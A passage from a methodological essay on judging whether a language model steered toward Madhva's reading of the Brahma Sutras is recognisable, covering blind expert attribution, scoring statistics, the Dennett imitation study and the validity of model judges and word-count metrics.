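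The expert judges the unsteered, random-vector and human control texts together with the steered ones. A specialist who has read Madhva's commentary many times may recognise a passage from memory, so the human text can instead be a fresh paraphrase, a passage from a less familiar follower of Madhva, or a new comment by a Dvaita scholar. Putting all the human texts into similar modern English also keeps the expert from recognising Thibaut's or Subba Rau's translation style.

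The length of a comment can reveal the answer to a judge. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked blind and sighted people to describe crossing a street, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group, with no limit on length. Blind people's genuine descriptions averaged 338 words and sighted people's imitations of them averaged 184, so a judge could have done quite well by choosing the longer text. Cutting every comment at the first full stop after, say, 100 words would remove most of the difference in length, but is acceptable only if it leaves the argument intact. Quotation marks, dashes, headings and the spelling of Sanskrit names should also be uniform.

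The expert reads the comments one at a time in random order. Arsal and colleagues chose this over the original game's side-by-side comparison because picking the better of two answers does not show that either is good. Showing the three comments on one aphorism together would also let an expert who recognises two of them identify the third by elimination. For the same reason, the experimenter should not say how many comments belong to each school.

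The experts can answer Madhva, Ramanuja, Shankara or "none of these". Without the last option, they would have to assign a muddled or generic comment to some school, and a lucky guess would look like a recognised perspective. They can also use this option for an unsteered comment that takes no side.

After each answer, the expert rates their confidence, say from 0 to 10, and writes a sentence explaining their choice. High accuracy with low confidence suggests that the comments carry faint but real signs of the school, while low accuracy with high confidence suggests that something in them is misleading. The reasons show whether the expert relied on doctrine ("makes release depend on grace") or on surface features ("sounds devotional"). Giving a reason should be compulsory, because people otherwise skip it. Arsal and colleagues had to discard 630 of the 4,206 reasons attached to correct decisions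 because the judges had left them empty or written something like "idk".

### Scoring thirty comments

Suppose one expert labels the thirty steered comments as follows (the numbers are invented) and never uses "none of these". This kind of table, with the intended labels in the rows and the expert's labels in the columns, is called a confusion matrix.

| Steered toward | Labelled Madhva | Labelled Ramanuja | Labelled Shankara |
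|---|---|---|---|
| Madhva | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Ramanuja | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Shankara | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 16 | 6 | 8 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal, and there are 8 + 3 + 7 = 18 of them. Someone guessing among three schools would get a third right on average, or 10. The binomial distribution gives the probability that a guesser gets at least k of the thirty right:

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(30, i) × (1/3)^i × (2/3)^(30−i), summed over i from k to 30

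Here X is the number of correct guesses and C(30, i) is the number of ways to choose which i comments the guesser gets right. The probability of 14 or more correct guesses is 0.090 and that of 15 or more is 0.043, so 15 is the lowest score that beats chance at the usual 5% level. The 1% level requires 17. Someone guessing at random would match or beat this expert's score of 18 about once in 400 attempts.

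If the expert had answered "none of these" for six comments, the guessing rate would apply to the other 24. Chance would then give 8 correct answers, and the threshold would be 13.

An expert can beat chance overall without being able to recognise Madhva. One who always recognised Shankara but guessed at random between Madhva and Ramanuja would average 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 correct answers, well above the threshold. Since Ramanuja is the closer rival, the twenty comments steered toward him or Madhva are the more important test. Random guessing gets ten of these right on average, and beating that at the 5% level takes 15, but the expert in the table got 11.

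The expert also favours one label, calling 16 of the 30 comments Madhva's. This makes the score of 8 out of 10 for Madhva look better than it is. Comparing the hit rate (the share of a school's comments that receive its label) with the false-alarm rate (the share of other comments that receive the same label) corrects for this.

| School | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
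| Madhva | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| Ramanuja | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Shankara | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 2.17 |

After the correction, Shankara is the school that the expert recognises best, although Madhva had the highest hit rate. The last column is a measure from signal-detection theory, the statistical study of how people tell a signal from noise:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

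The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A judge with a d′ of zero cannot tell the texts apart, however often they use the label. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes d′ infinite, so with only ten comments per school the plain difference is often easier to use.

Arsal and colleagues' judges showed such a bias, tending to call a description genuine whichever group it came from. On d′, which allows for this bias, blind judges scored 0.94 at telling blind speakers from sighted pretenders, while sighted judges who rarely met blind people scored 0.44.

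Using equal numbers of comments for each school protects the total score from this kind of bias. With ten comments from each school, an expert who answered "Madhva" every time would still score 10 out of 30. If twenty of the thirty comments came from Madhva's vector, the same expert would score 20.

### Counting judgments and measuring agreement

Ten experts who each label the thirty comments produce 300 judgments, and it is tempting to treat them as 300 separate pieces of evidence. But a comment that happens to contain an obvious clue will be easy for everyone, and one that is misleading will mislead most of them. Judgments of the same comment therefore tend to be right or wrong together. A common approximation for the number of independent judgments they are worth is

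effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of judgments, m is the number of judgments per comment and ρ is the correlation between judgments of the same comment. With N = 300, m = 10 and ρ = 0.4, the result is about 65. Comments on the same aphorism are also related, and judgments by the same expert share that expert's habits, which can reduce the effective number further.

Arsal and colleagues criticised earlier analyses of the imitation game for treating repeated contributions from the same people as independent. They used a mixed model, a regression with separate terms for variation between judges and between the descriptions being judged. On the model's scale, the tendency to receive the answer "genuine" had a standard deviation of 0.39 across descriptions, and the tendency to give it had a standard deviation of 0.25 across judges. Adding judges would have done little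 to address the variation between descriptions.

With only ten aphorisms, a simpler calculation may be more reliable. For each aphorism, the experimenter takes the share of experts who label the Madhva-steered comment "Madhva" and subtracts the share who give that label to the Ramanuja-steered comment. The experimenter then applies the sign-flipping test already described to the ten differences.

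Agreement between experts needs its own measure, since two people who both overuse one label will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two experts agree on 21 of the 30 comments, and each uses the three labels 16, 6 and 8 times, as in the first table. Observed agreement is 0.70. The agreement expected by chance is (16² + 6² + 8²)/30², or about 0.40, so κ is about 0.50. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to larger panels and allows for missing answers. Neither statistic measures accuracy, because two experts could agree perfectly while both attributing every Ramanuja comment to Madhva.

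### The Dennett experiment

In the best-known experiment with experts on a single thinker, the experts had to pick out the genuine text. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They then asked Dennett ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God. He wrote new answers of 40 to 122 words, so no expert could have remembered them.

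The fine-tuned model answered the same questions, prompted with only the question and a cue for Dennett to reply. The researchers collected four answers to each question. They discarded answers more than five words shorter than Dennett's, cut longer ones at the next full stop, and made the quotation marks and dashes uniform. They also discarded one answer that described Dennett in the third person and one that might offend, but they never chose answers for quality. One question took 22 attempts to yield four usable answers.

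Of the 425 participants, 25 were experts whom Dennett or Strasser had nominated, and 68% of these had read more than a thousand pages of Dennett's work. Another 302 were readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog, and 98 were paid participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett. For each question, the experts and blog readers saw five answers in random order, picked the one they thought was Dennett's, and rated all five for how much they sounded like him.

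The researchers had predicted that the experts would get at least 80% right. The experts got 51%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The blog readers, more than half of whom had advanced degrees in philosophy, got 48%, which was not detectably worse. The Splintered Mind's *Results* (2022), Schwitzgebel's first account of the experiment, adds that no expert got all ten right and only one got nine.

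The experts chose Dennett's answer 51% of the time. The rest of their choices were split among four machine answers per question, about 12% each on average, so the result doesn't show that half the model's answers passed for Dennett's. The experts also rated his answers 3.73 out of 5 for likeness, compared with 2.34 for the model's. Nine of the forty machine answers were not chosen by any expert.

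Accuracy ranged from 20% to 80% across questions. The two easiest questions asked about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor. Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model used surnames or, in one answer, only pronouns, and some participants later said they had noticed this. Without these two questions, the experts' accuracy falls to 44%. The published confidence interval, 42% to 60%, accounts for variation among experts but not among questions, so a different set of ten questions could have given a result outside it.

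On two questions, more experts chose a machine answer than Dennett's. One asked whether people could ever build a robot with beliefs. Dennett replied that existing smart machines don't have beliefs because they are not autonomous agents, and joked that the best way to make a robot with beliefs was still to have a baby. Of the 25 experts, 5 chose his answer. Eleven chose a machine answer that credited some existing robots with beliefs and cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Eight chose another machine answer, which treated the internal representations of chess computers as useful fictions.

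The experts had some reason for this. Dennett's early work suggests that he was willing to attribute beliefs to machines generously, and he later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence about chess computers as very limited agents. The second machine answer was also longer than the rule allowed, because of a counting error that Schwitzgebel found afterwards.

The other question asked whether human beings have free will. Dennett answered that anyone able to ask for reasons and weigh them has it, and that losing this ability would mean "we'd have to institutionalize you". Eight experts picked his answer, while eleven picked a bland machine answer that distinguished several kinds of freedom, beginning with freedom from physical constraint. Compatibilists, who hold that free will can exist even if physical causes determine everything people do, often start from that distinction,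 and Dennett was a prominent compatibilist.

The experts caught some answers that misrepresented Dennett. The two answers they rated lowest, at 1.20 out of 5, described consciousness as one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe and compared the ill-treatment of animals to the ill-treatment of a stone. The researchers agreed these were not at all like Dennett. The researchers also checked whether the model had copied its training texts and found only 21 matches of six words or more, mostly stock phrases.

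The experiment did not test whether experts could tell Dennett's perspective from that of a rival such as Chalmers, because every answer was presented as possibly Dennett's. More experts would not fix this. Many compatibilists could have given the bland answer on freedom. The experts also could not ask follow-up questions, which Schwitzgebel and colleagues expected would have exposed the model. The 51% result comes from a 2020 model, so it is weak evidence of how experts would do against current ones.

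### Trained writers and classical Chinese scholars

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared imitations with each other instead of with genuine texts. Writers trained in creative-writing programmes wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of fifty award-winning authors, and so did commercial models. Judges read an unlabelled pair of excerpts, one human and one machine, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

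When the models worked only from prompts, judges with the same kind of training strongly preferred the human excerpts. The odds ratio for the machine text was 0.16 on style and 0.13 on quality, where 1 means no preference. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors' works, the odds ratios rose to 8.16 on style and 1.87 on quality, both in favour of the machine text. The experts' verdict therefore depended on how the researchers had produced the imitation, so each method needs its own test.

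Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Efficiently Building a Domain-Specific Large Language Model from Scratch*, trained a small model called AI Taiyan to explain and translate ancient Chinese texts. Two expert graders, both graduate students in classical Chinese, scored explanations of 200 difficult words in context by AI Taiyan, GPT-4 and other graduate students. They saw the answers without names and in random order. A correct and precise explanation earned 1 point, a nearly correct one earned half a point and a wrong one earned nothing.

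The graders first practised on a pilot set and discussed the criteria. They had reference answers and could consult other sources. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They judged 86.5% of AI Taiyan's explanations at least partly correct, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4 and 45% for the students, who had worked without reference books.

Four doctoral students then graded translations of 200 passages on a five-point scale, and their grades had a correlation of 0.75. Baidu Translate averaged 1.36 and GPT-4 averaged 3.76. On a separate set of passages, the two systems had scored almost equally on two automatic measures of overlap with human translations, which is a good reason to use expert readers.

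The same procedure can be used to test steering, but the graders may not agree as closely. A dictionary or scholarly edition can usually settle what a word means in context, while attributing a comment to Madhva or Ramanuja depends on what the grader considers essential to each. A rank correlation can also hide a difference in severity, because two graders who rank the answers in the same order correlate perfectly even if one always gives lower marks.

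None of these experiments used activation steering. Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, Chakrabarty and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues trained a model from scratch before fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning on an author's works can teach a model new things about the author, which adding a vector probably cannot do. The success rates therefore don't predict how well steering will work, but experts judging a steered model are likely to make the same kinds of mistakes.

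### Where expert judgment goes wrong, and what helps

Experts may choose the answer that best fits their stereotype of a thinker. On free will, many of them chose a textbook compatibilist answer over Dennett's own, which was a joke. The model may also have overused his habitual phrasing. Schwitzgebel and colleagues counted five-word strings that also occurred in Dennett's published works and found somewhat more of them, relative to length, in the model's answers than in his. They suggested that the model might be a "supernormal" Dennett.

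A vector is likely to produce the same effect, because averaging over many passages preserves what recurs in them. The steered model could then assert the supremacy of Vishnu and the reality of difference whatever the aphorism is about. To detect this, the experimenter can include genuine but untypical passages, such as one where Madhva deals with a narrow point of grammar, and see whether experts reject them. As another control, the experimenter can attach a summary of Madhva's general doctrines to an unrelated aphorism. Experts who judge the interpretation of the aphorism should mark the summary down, and asking them "would Madhva say this about this aphorism?" encourages them to do so.

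Discussion among experts can make the stereotype stronger. Evans and colleagues ran 84 imitation games about gender, some with individual players and some with teams of two or three. Pretenders did worse at fooling the judges when teams wrote the questions and the genuine answers. But teams also asked about a narrower range of experience. Several subjects that women raised when playing alone, including homosexuality and one-night stands, did not come up when they played in teams. Evans and colleagues concluded that members of a group typically expect a narrower range of behavior from each other than they show. A panel of Dvaita scholars should therefore label the comments separately before discussing them, and the experimenter should keep the labels from before and after the discussion.

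Schwitzgebel and colleagues standardised the punctuation but overlooked first names that gave answers away, and learned about them in conversation after the test. Asking the experts to write down their reasons during the test would have shown how many relied on the names. In the Vedanta case, testers can remove a distinctive spelling or a translator's favourite phrase. "Vishnu" is harder to remove because Madhva identifies Brahman with Vishnu, so the name is part of his reading as well as a clue to it. Removing such words from all the texts and testing again shows how much the experts depend on them.

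Experts can also mistake fluent prose for a faithful reading. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked about style and quality separately, and after fine-tuning the machine's advantage was much larger on style, so their experts distinguished the two. Even so, an expert judging doctrine may be generous to a well-written paragraph whose argument is slightly wrong. The two invented comments given earlier, the polished one that ends in Shankara's doctrine and the plain one that gives Madhva's reason, could serve as checks. An expert who labels the polished one "Madhva" and the plain one "none of these" is responding to the style. The experimenter can also ask for separate ratings of the writing, the conclusion and the reasons.

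Experts sometimes disagree about the school itself. A follower of Madhva trained in the sixteenth-century debates with Advaita may accept an argument that a historian of the thirteenth century would call foreign to Madhva. Evans and colleagues expect imitation to be easier when the target group is varied, because more answers seem plausible. Deciding in advance whether to test for Madhva's own reading or his school's removes some of the disagreement, and the experts' judgments of the genuine texts show how much remains. If they assign Madhva's own passages to him only 60% of the time, nobody should expect 90% for steered comments. Passages on which the experts split evenly are of little use for scoring the vector, but the researchers have to drop them before anyone sees the labels for the steered comments.

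Finally, there may be very few judges. The Dennett study had only 25 experts, even though Dennett was famous, alive and able to help nominate them. A study of Madhva might find five, some of them perhaps with the same teacher. Having each expert judge more comments can partly make up for this, and the extra comments should cover new aphorisms. An expert who is right half the time in the long run has only a 57% chance of reaching the threshold of 15 out of 30. With 60 comments the threshold is 27, and the same expert has about an 82% chance of reaching it.

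Adding more comments to the test does not make five scholars representative of the field, so the experimenter should report each one's score and training. If one scores 26 out of 30 and the other four score 11 each, the average of 14 hides the difference between them. The experts' written reasons may show whether the high scorer knows Madhva far better than the rest or has found a clue in the formatting.

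## Lay raters and language models as judges

Few steering studies use experts. Most use a second language model, called the model judge, to score the steered texts. Some also ask lay raters, who have no special knowledge of the subject, to score a sample of the texts as a check.

Researchers use language models as judges mainly because there are so many texts to score. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts, with ten instructions per concept and 14 steering strengths, which makes 70,000 texts for one method at one layer of one model. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026), each human rater took about half an hour to score 17 or 18 texts of this kind. At that pace, 70,000 texts would take one person about 2,000 hours. *AxBench* used GPT-4o-mini as its judge, which cost 15 cents per million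 input tokens.

Judging the concepts in AxBench doesn't require experts either. The concepts include "references to rental services and associated equipment" and biographical information about a person, which any reader can recognise. Wu and colleagues took them from automatically written descriptions of features inside the model, and they note that these descriptions tend to focus on single words and miss more abstract ideas. A judging scheme that works for these concepts may therefore not work for a perspective as abstract as a school of theology.

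*MetaSteer* (2026), which also cites the high cost of human annotation, warns that in steering research a single model often both writes and scores the texts. AxBench has a version of this problem, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the example texts from which the researchers built the vectors and then scored the steered models' output. If GPT-4o-mini gives higher scores to prose like its own, a vector that reproduces its style will score higher for that reason.

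### The AxBench scores

The judge reads each text three times, with a different prompt each time, and gives a score of 0, 1 or 2.

| Score | What the judge sees | What a 2 means | What the prompt says to disregard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | The text and the name of the concept | The text incorporates the concept fully and naturally | Grammar and logical coherence |
| Instruction | The text and the instruction | The text is clearly on the instruction's topic | Grammar, coherence and informativeness |
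| Fluency | The text alone | The text is fluent and almost perfect | Completeness, relevance and informativeness |

Wu and colleagues first tried a single prompt for everything, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. They added the fluency score because a model could otherwise score well by producing fragments related to the concept and the instruction. The judge writes a short explanation before each score, which worked much better in their trials than asking for the score directly.

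The harmonic mean combines the three scores. With C, I and F for concept, instruction and fluency,

total = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and the total is 0 if any of the three is 0. In one of the published examples, the instruction was to explain natural selection and the concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". A weakly steered model compared natural selection to a playground where the child who is best at a particular skill gets a treat. The judge gave it 0 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency. The ordinary average would be 1, half the maximum, but the harmonic mean is 0. A prompted model that compared nature to a sculptor scored 1, 2 and 2, for a total of 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5.

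A text's total can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so the share of texts scoring above zero can't exceed the average total. Texts steered with vectors made by the mean-difference recipe averaged 0.24 over the four combinations of model and layer, even at the best strength for each concept, so at least three quarters of them must have scored zero. Prompting averaged 0.89.

A total of zero does not show what went wrong. In another example, strong steering produced a passage about picnics, laughter and a gentle breeze, with nothing about natural selection. Under the scheme's rules, it should score high on the concept and 0 on the instruction. The published scores are reversed and match those of the playground text, so they are probably a copying error, but the total is zero either way. An experimenter steering toward Madhva should report the three scores separately, to show whether a comment failed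 because it contained nothing of Madhva or because it ignored the aphorism.

None of the three prompts requires the judge to check whether the argument holds together, and two include an instruction to ignore coherence. This does little harm when the target is a topic, but a judge following these prompts could give 2 on every score to the earlier invented comment that uses Madhva's vocabulary and ends in Shankara's doctrine.

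The judge also influences which texts it scores. Wu and colleagues chose each steering strength by the judge's total scores on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half. This split protects against choosing strengths that happened to suit a few instructions, but not against the judge's biases. If the judge overrates comments that repeat "Vishnu", the procedure will select a strength at which the model repeats "Vishnu".

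### How people's ratings compare

Researchers have checked model judges against people several times, mostly on a small scale. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the check behind AxBench. *MetaSteer* and the paper by Xenos and colleagues report their own checks. So do *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), which steered models toward explaining ideas by analogy, and *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which steered diffusion language models, a type that does not write strictly from left to right.

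| Check | People | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, in Yang and colleagues | 5 | 30 each | Correlation of 0.57 among people, 0.58 between people and judge |
| *MetaSteer* | 1 | 50 | Intraclass correlation of about 0.70 |
| Xenos and colleagues | 23 | 296, of which 202 had one rater | Rank correlation of 0.55 for concept, 0.55 for instruction, 0.19 for fluency |
| *From Geometry to Behavior* | 15 | 90 | People and judge agreed about twice as strongly on analogy quality as across different qualities |
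| *Steering Without Breaking* | 2 of its authors | 100 | The authors marked whether they agreed with the judge's labels |

In the answer-remapping experiments, Gao and colleagues also compared their judges with blinded people, on 180 responses, and found close agreement.

The AxBench result means that the model agreed with the five lay raters about as well as they agreed with each other. But the sample is small, and a single correlation of 0.58 computed from 30 texts has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.78.

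*MetaSteer*'s figure is higher but harder to interpret. There was only one annotator, a postgraduate student who spoke English as a second language, so there is no way to tell how closely two people would have agreed. The form of intraclass correlation is also unaffected by constant differences in severity, so a judge that always scored one point higher than the annotator could still get a perfect result.

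Xenos and colleagues ran the most carefully described of these checks. They used ten concepts, including fishing, dog training and islands, and compared texts from four steering methods and an unsteered model. Raters did not know which method had produced a text, and no rater saw two responses to the same instruction. They first rated fluency from the text alone, then saw the instruction, and only then the concept, and they could not go back. Two trial items with known answers screened out careless raters. One repeated a sentence three times and had to be rated 0 for fluency, and the other was unrelated to its concept and had to be rated 0 for relevance to it.

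Human raters and the model judge, Qwen2.5-32B, ranked the five methods in the same order, but they agreed much less on individual texts. This is partly because the human ratings were noisy. Most texts had only one rater, and when there were more, they gave the same concept score only 55% of the time. The result gives some support for using a model judge to test whether steered comments score higher on average than controls, but not for using one to decide whether a particular comment succeeded.

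Fluency had the weakest correlation because the human scores varied little. People gave the top score of 2 to 228 of the 296 texts, while the judge gave 175 of them a 1. This difference in severity also affects the totals. A text that scores 2 for both concept and instruction gets a total of 2 if its fluency score is 2, but 1.5 if its fluency score is 1.

In *From Geometry to Behavior*, fifteen paid raters gave 1,318 ratings to explanations of 30 ideas. Each idea had a prompted, a steered and a literal version, and the raters did not know which was which. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.637. Their scores for analogy quality correlated twice as strongly with the judge's scores for analogy quality as with its scores for fluency or instruction-following. This suggests that the judge's analogy scores reflected the analogies rather than good prose in general,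 which is evidence of discriminant validity that the other checks mostly lack.

The raters gave the prompted explanations 3.80 on average, the steered ones 3.16 and the literal ones 1.32. With differences this large, a judge can get a good correlation just by telling literal explanations from the rest. Agreement was lower for the model that responded least to steering, which the paper attributes to the smaller differences between its texts. An experimenter testing for perspective should therefore also compute agreement within the steered comments alone, because mixing in unsteered comments and gibberish will make the judge look better than it is at rating steered ones.

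In *Steering Without Breaking*, the two authors could see the judge's label before deciding whether it was right, and people tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown. On the topic labels, they agreed with each other 95% of the time, but the reported coefficient was only 0.43. Such a gap is typical when nearly all the answers are the same. A human rater should give a label before seeing the judge's label, if they see it at all.

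### Can an earlier check cover a new perspective?

SteerScope, a larger set of tests by Yang and colleagues, compares 23 steering methods and baselines on 15 measures. It uses GPT-4o-mini for the three AxBench scores and relies on AxBench's earlier comparison with five people to justify this. That is reasonable for much of the work, because the judge, scales, list of concepts and steered models are the same or nearly so. It is less reasonable for SteerScope's instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, since AxBench's instructions are in English.

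It is much more doubtful whether the same check could justify a "Madhva" score. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared models with people on 20 evaluation tasks and found that agreement varied widely between datasets. Agreement can also vary within a single study. Adarsh and colleagues' judge agreed well enough with a human annotator on only some features of the prose. In the check by Xenos and colleagues, the same judge and people, rating the same texts, agreed moderately about concepts and hardly at all about fluency.

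Agreement between a judge and people on one question about one kind of text is weak evidence that they will agree on another. AxBench compared GPT-4o-mini with five people and found that it recognises ordinary concepts about as well as they do. Neither they nor other lay raters could show whether it recognises Madhva's reading of "therefore", because they don't know what his reading is. If lay raters and a judge both call every devout comment Dvaita, they will agree almost perfectly even if neither can recognise his reading.

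Each new perspective therefore needs its own check, though a small one can be enough if the people doing it know the perspective well. Two Dvaita scholars could each label the same sixty comments, including some written by humans and some steered toward Ramanuja, without seeing the judge's answers. The experimenter could then compare each scholar's labels with the judge's and with the other scholar's. If the judge agrees with the scholars about as well as they agree with each other, it can score the thousands of comments they have no time to read.

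### Looking for the target

The larger problem is the question the judge has to answer, and more human ratings would not fix it. In AxBench, the concept prompt names the target and asks the judge to point out references to it. With Madhva as the target, the judge will find signs of him in almost any devotional comment on the Brahma Sutras. Nothing in the prompt requires the judge to check whether another commentator fits better.

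Suppose a judge, asked whether a comment expresses Madhva's view, says yes to 90% of comments that do, 80% of comments that express Ramanuja's view and 10% of unsteered comments (the numbers are invented). A vector that makes the model write like Ramanuja would raise the Madhva score from 10% to 80%. The vector would seem to work, and scoring more comments would not reveal the mistake. An expert who had to choose between the two schools, as in blind attribution, would label most of these comments "Ramanuja".

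The human checks don't detect this weakness because the raters answered the same kind of question as the judge. In *MetaSteer* the annotator got the same prompt as the judge, and in *From Geometry to Behavior* the raters used the judge's scoring guide. The raters in Xenos and colleagues' study didn't know which method produced each text, but they knew the target when they scored it. High agreement therefore shows that the judge answers the question as people do, but not that the question can separate the target from its rivals.

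Xenos and colleagues also had to change the wording of the concept scale for their human raters. AxBench gives the top score for "stronger and more natural integration", which raters took to mean that the concept should suit the instruction, so they kept marking down texts where it seemed out of place. Because steering deliberately pushes a concept into unrelated answers, the researchers told raters to ignore whether it belonged there. This rule is sensible for concepts like islands or dog training, but for a commentary it removes the most useful part of the rating, since a comment that asserts the supremacy of Vishnu under an aphorism about something else does not follow Madhva's reading of that aphorism.

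SteerScope's results show that a score for the concept's presence can stay the same while the text gets worse. On the smaller of its two models, mean-difference vectors raised the concept score by 0.31 both with English instructions and with instructions in the other four languages. But relevance fell by 0.27 with English instructions and by 0.61 with the others, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58, all on the scale from 0 to 2. SteerScope also measures side effects that AxBench leaves out, such as changes in mathematical ability and social bias. When Yang and colleagues averaged eleven side effects, no activation-steering method achieved a higher concept score than their main prompting baseline without doing more damage.

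The political experiment did better in one respect. Kim and colleagues' seven-point scale ran from liberal to conservative, so a statement could not score high on both. But such a scale compares the intended view with only one rival. On a similar scale from Shankara to Madhva, a comment that scored 5 out of 7 might be a weak statement of Madhva's view or a full statement of Ramanuja's. With three schools, the judge needs to score each one separately or choose among labels.

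### Blinding the model judge

A better test gives the model judge the same task as an expert, which is to read an unlabelled comment and choose between Madhva, Ramanuja, Shankara and "none of these". The judge can also score the comment for each school separately, which makes it easier to see when a comment states only what two schools share. It should not be the model that was steered or the one that wrote the training texts. The order of the options should change from comment to comment, since a model may favour an option because of its place in the list or its letter. Unlike an expert, a model can judge the comments for every steering strength, control and aphorism in the experiment.

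The evidence for using a language model as a judge is encouraging but limited. Xu and Sun's judge scored every answer for both Kantian and utilitarian ethics, and its scores clearly separated the two when a prompt told the tested model which one to use. This makes it more believable that the judge found little difference between the steering vectors because there was little to find. But no human checked the scores, and Kantian and utilitarian ethics are easier to tell apart than the views of Madhva and Ramanuja.

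AxBench provides another test, because Wu and colleagues also had their judge detect concepts in texts with known labels. They measured success by the probability that a text containing the concept gets a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judge averaged 0.929 and a simple classifier that only counted words averaged 0.914, so on these concepts a language model's understanding of the text added very little.

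Some of the texts without the concept were deliberately difficult because they contained a related word in a different sense, as a text about river banks would for the concept of finance. But the procedure accepted a second sense only if it had "no overlap whatsoever" with the concept. Rival schools of Vedanta, by contrast, use the same words in nearly the same senses, comment on the same lines and disagree about what follows from them. A judge's score of 0.929 on texts with unrelated senses therefore does not predict how well it would tell the intended school's commentary from a rival's, such as Ramanuja's.

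A model judge may also share the steered model's mistakes. If both learned about Madhva mainly from short summaries that present him as the devotional dualist, the steered model will repeat that summary and the judge will recognise it as Madhva's perspective. Using a judge from another company helps only a little, because companies train their models on much of the same text. The risk of shared mistakes is a stronger reason to involve a few experts than general distrust of models.

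An experimenter can use pairs of comments to test whether a judge responds to doctrine or only to wording. One comment paraphrases Madhva's reading of an aphorism. The other keeps the vocabulary and style but replaces his reason with Ramanuja's. For 1.1.1, it would say that the enquiry begins because the fruit of ritual passes away, not because Vishnu's grace brings release. A scholar should confirm that the change is enough to alter the attribution. If it is, a judge that responds to doctrine will change its label or lower its Madhva score, and a judge that gives both comments the same label and score is responding to their shared wording. A scholar could write twenty such pairs in a day or two, and they would work for any model judge.

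Lay raters can also choose among rival commentators if they know what each one holds. With a one-page summary of how each commentator explains "then", "therefore" and "Brahman", a careful reader could attempt to match comments to commentators. Raters would rely on the summary to judge what counts as Madhva, so a scholar should write it, and it should cover the aphorisms in the test without quoting any steered comment. Even then, lay raters will probably miss things that experts notice, as the sighted judges did in Arsal and colleagues' experiment. Lay raters are more useful for questions that need no knowledge of Vedanta, such as whether a comment contradicts itself or gives any reason for its conclusion, neither of which the AxBench prompts cover.

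## Counting vocabulary and citations

A script can count the words in every comment at every steering strength within seconds. It gives the same result each time, and anyone who doubts a score can look up which words produced it. A model judge has neither advantage. But word counts don't measure the claims and reasons that a comment expresses.

### A fixed word list

The simplest lexical metric is the share of a text's words that appear on a list drawn up beforehand:

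score = listed words / all words

Suppose the list for Madhva contains "Vishnu", "Lord", "grace" and "devotion". The polished invented comment given earlier, which ends in Shankara's doctrine, has 5 listed words out of 49, a score of 10%. The plain one, which gives Madhva's reason for the enquiry, has none out of 35, so the scores rank the two comments in the wrong order. Adding "God" to the list would match the plain comment, but it would also match much of Ramanuja's writing.

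*Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse* (Beijen, Pieterse and colleagues, 2025) compared a word list with two language models on about 886,000 sentences from the websites of nine environmental organisations. The list's religious terms came from two handbooks on religion and ecology, with words such as "love" and "hope" removed because they kept producing false hits. The list flagged 2.4% of the sentences as religious, GPT-4o mini 1.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 1.4%.

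The list and GPT-4o mini gave the same label to 98% of the sentences, most of which neither flagged. The list flagged 2.4% of all sentences and GPT-4o mini flagged 1.2%. Their 2% disagreement rate implies that both flagged about 0.8%, which is only a third of the sentences the list flagged.

Some of the list's other hits were mistakes, such as a sentence about farmland "devoted to raising animals" and another about a deal that "sacrifices communities of color". Both models recognised a line from Psalm 121 that the list missed because it contains none of the listed words. But the models are not a reliable standard either. GPT-4o mini still treated "Mother Earth" as non-religious after Beijen and colleagues reworded the prompt, which they consider an error. No human labelled the full set, so the figures measure how often the methods disagree, not how often each is wrong.

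### Words that separate two schools

"Lord" and "grace" are weak evidence for Madhva because Ramanuja uses them too. A better list would contain words that Madhva uses more often than his rivals do. An experimenter can find these words by comparing the commentaries, though this is harder than it seems.

In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) tried several ways to compare the parties' vocabulary in US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's word proportions from the other's, "to", "my" and "and" came out as some of the most Democratic words and "the" and "of" as some of the most Republican. The proportions of very common words vary most by chance, so these words dominate any list made by subtraction. Ratios instead favor rare words, and a word that only one party used has an infinite ratio. Republicans' odds of using a form of "baby"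 were 5.4 times the Democrats', which makes sense, but their odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high.

Monroe and colleagues recommend a log-odds ratio with a prior, divided by its uncertainty. For one word in the commentaries of Madhva and Ramanuja,

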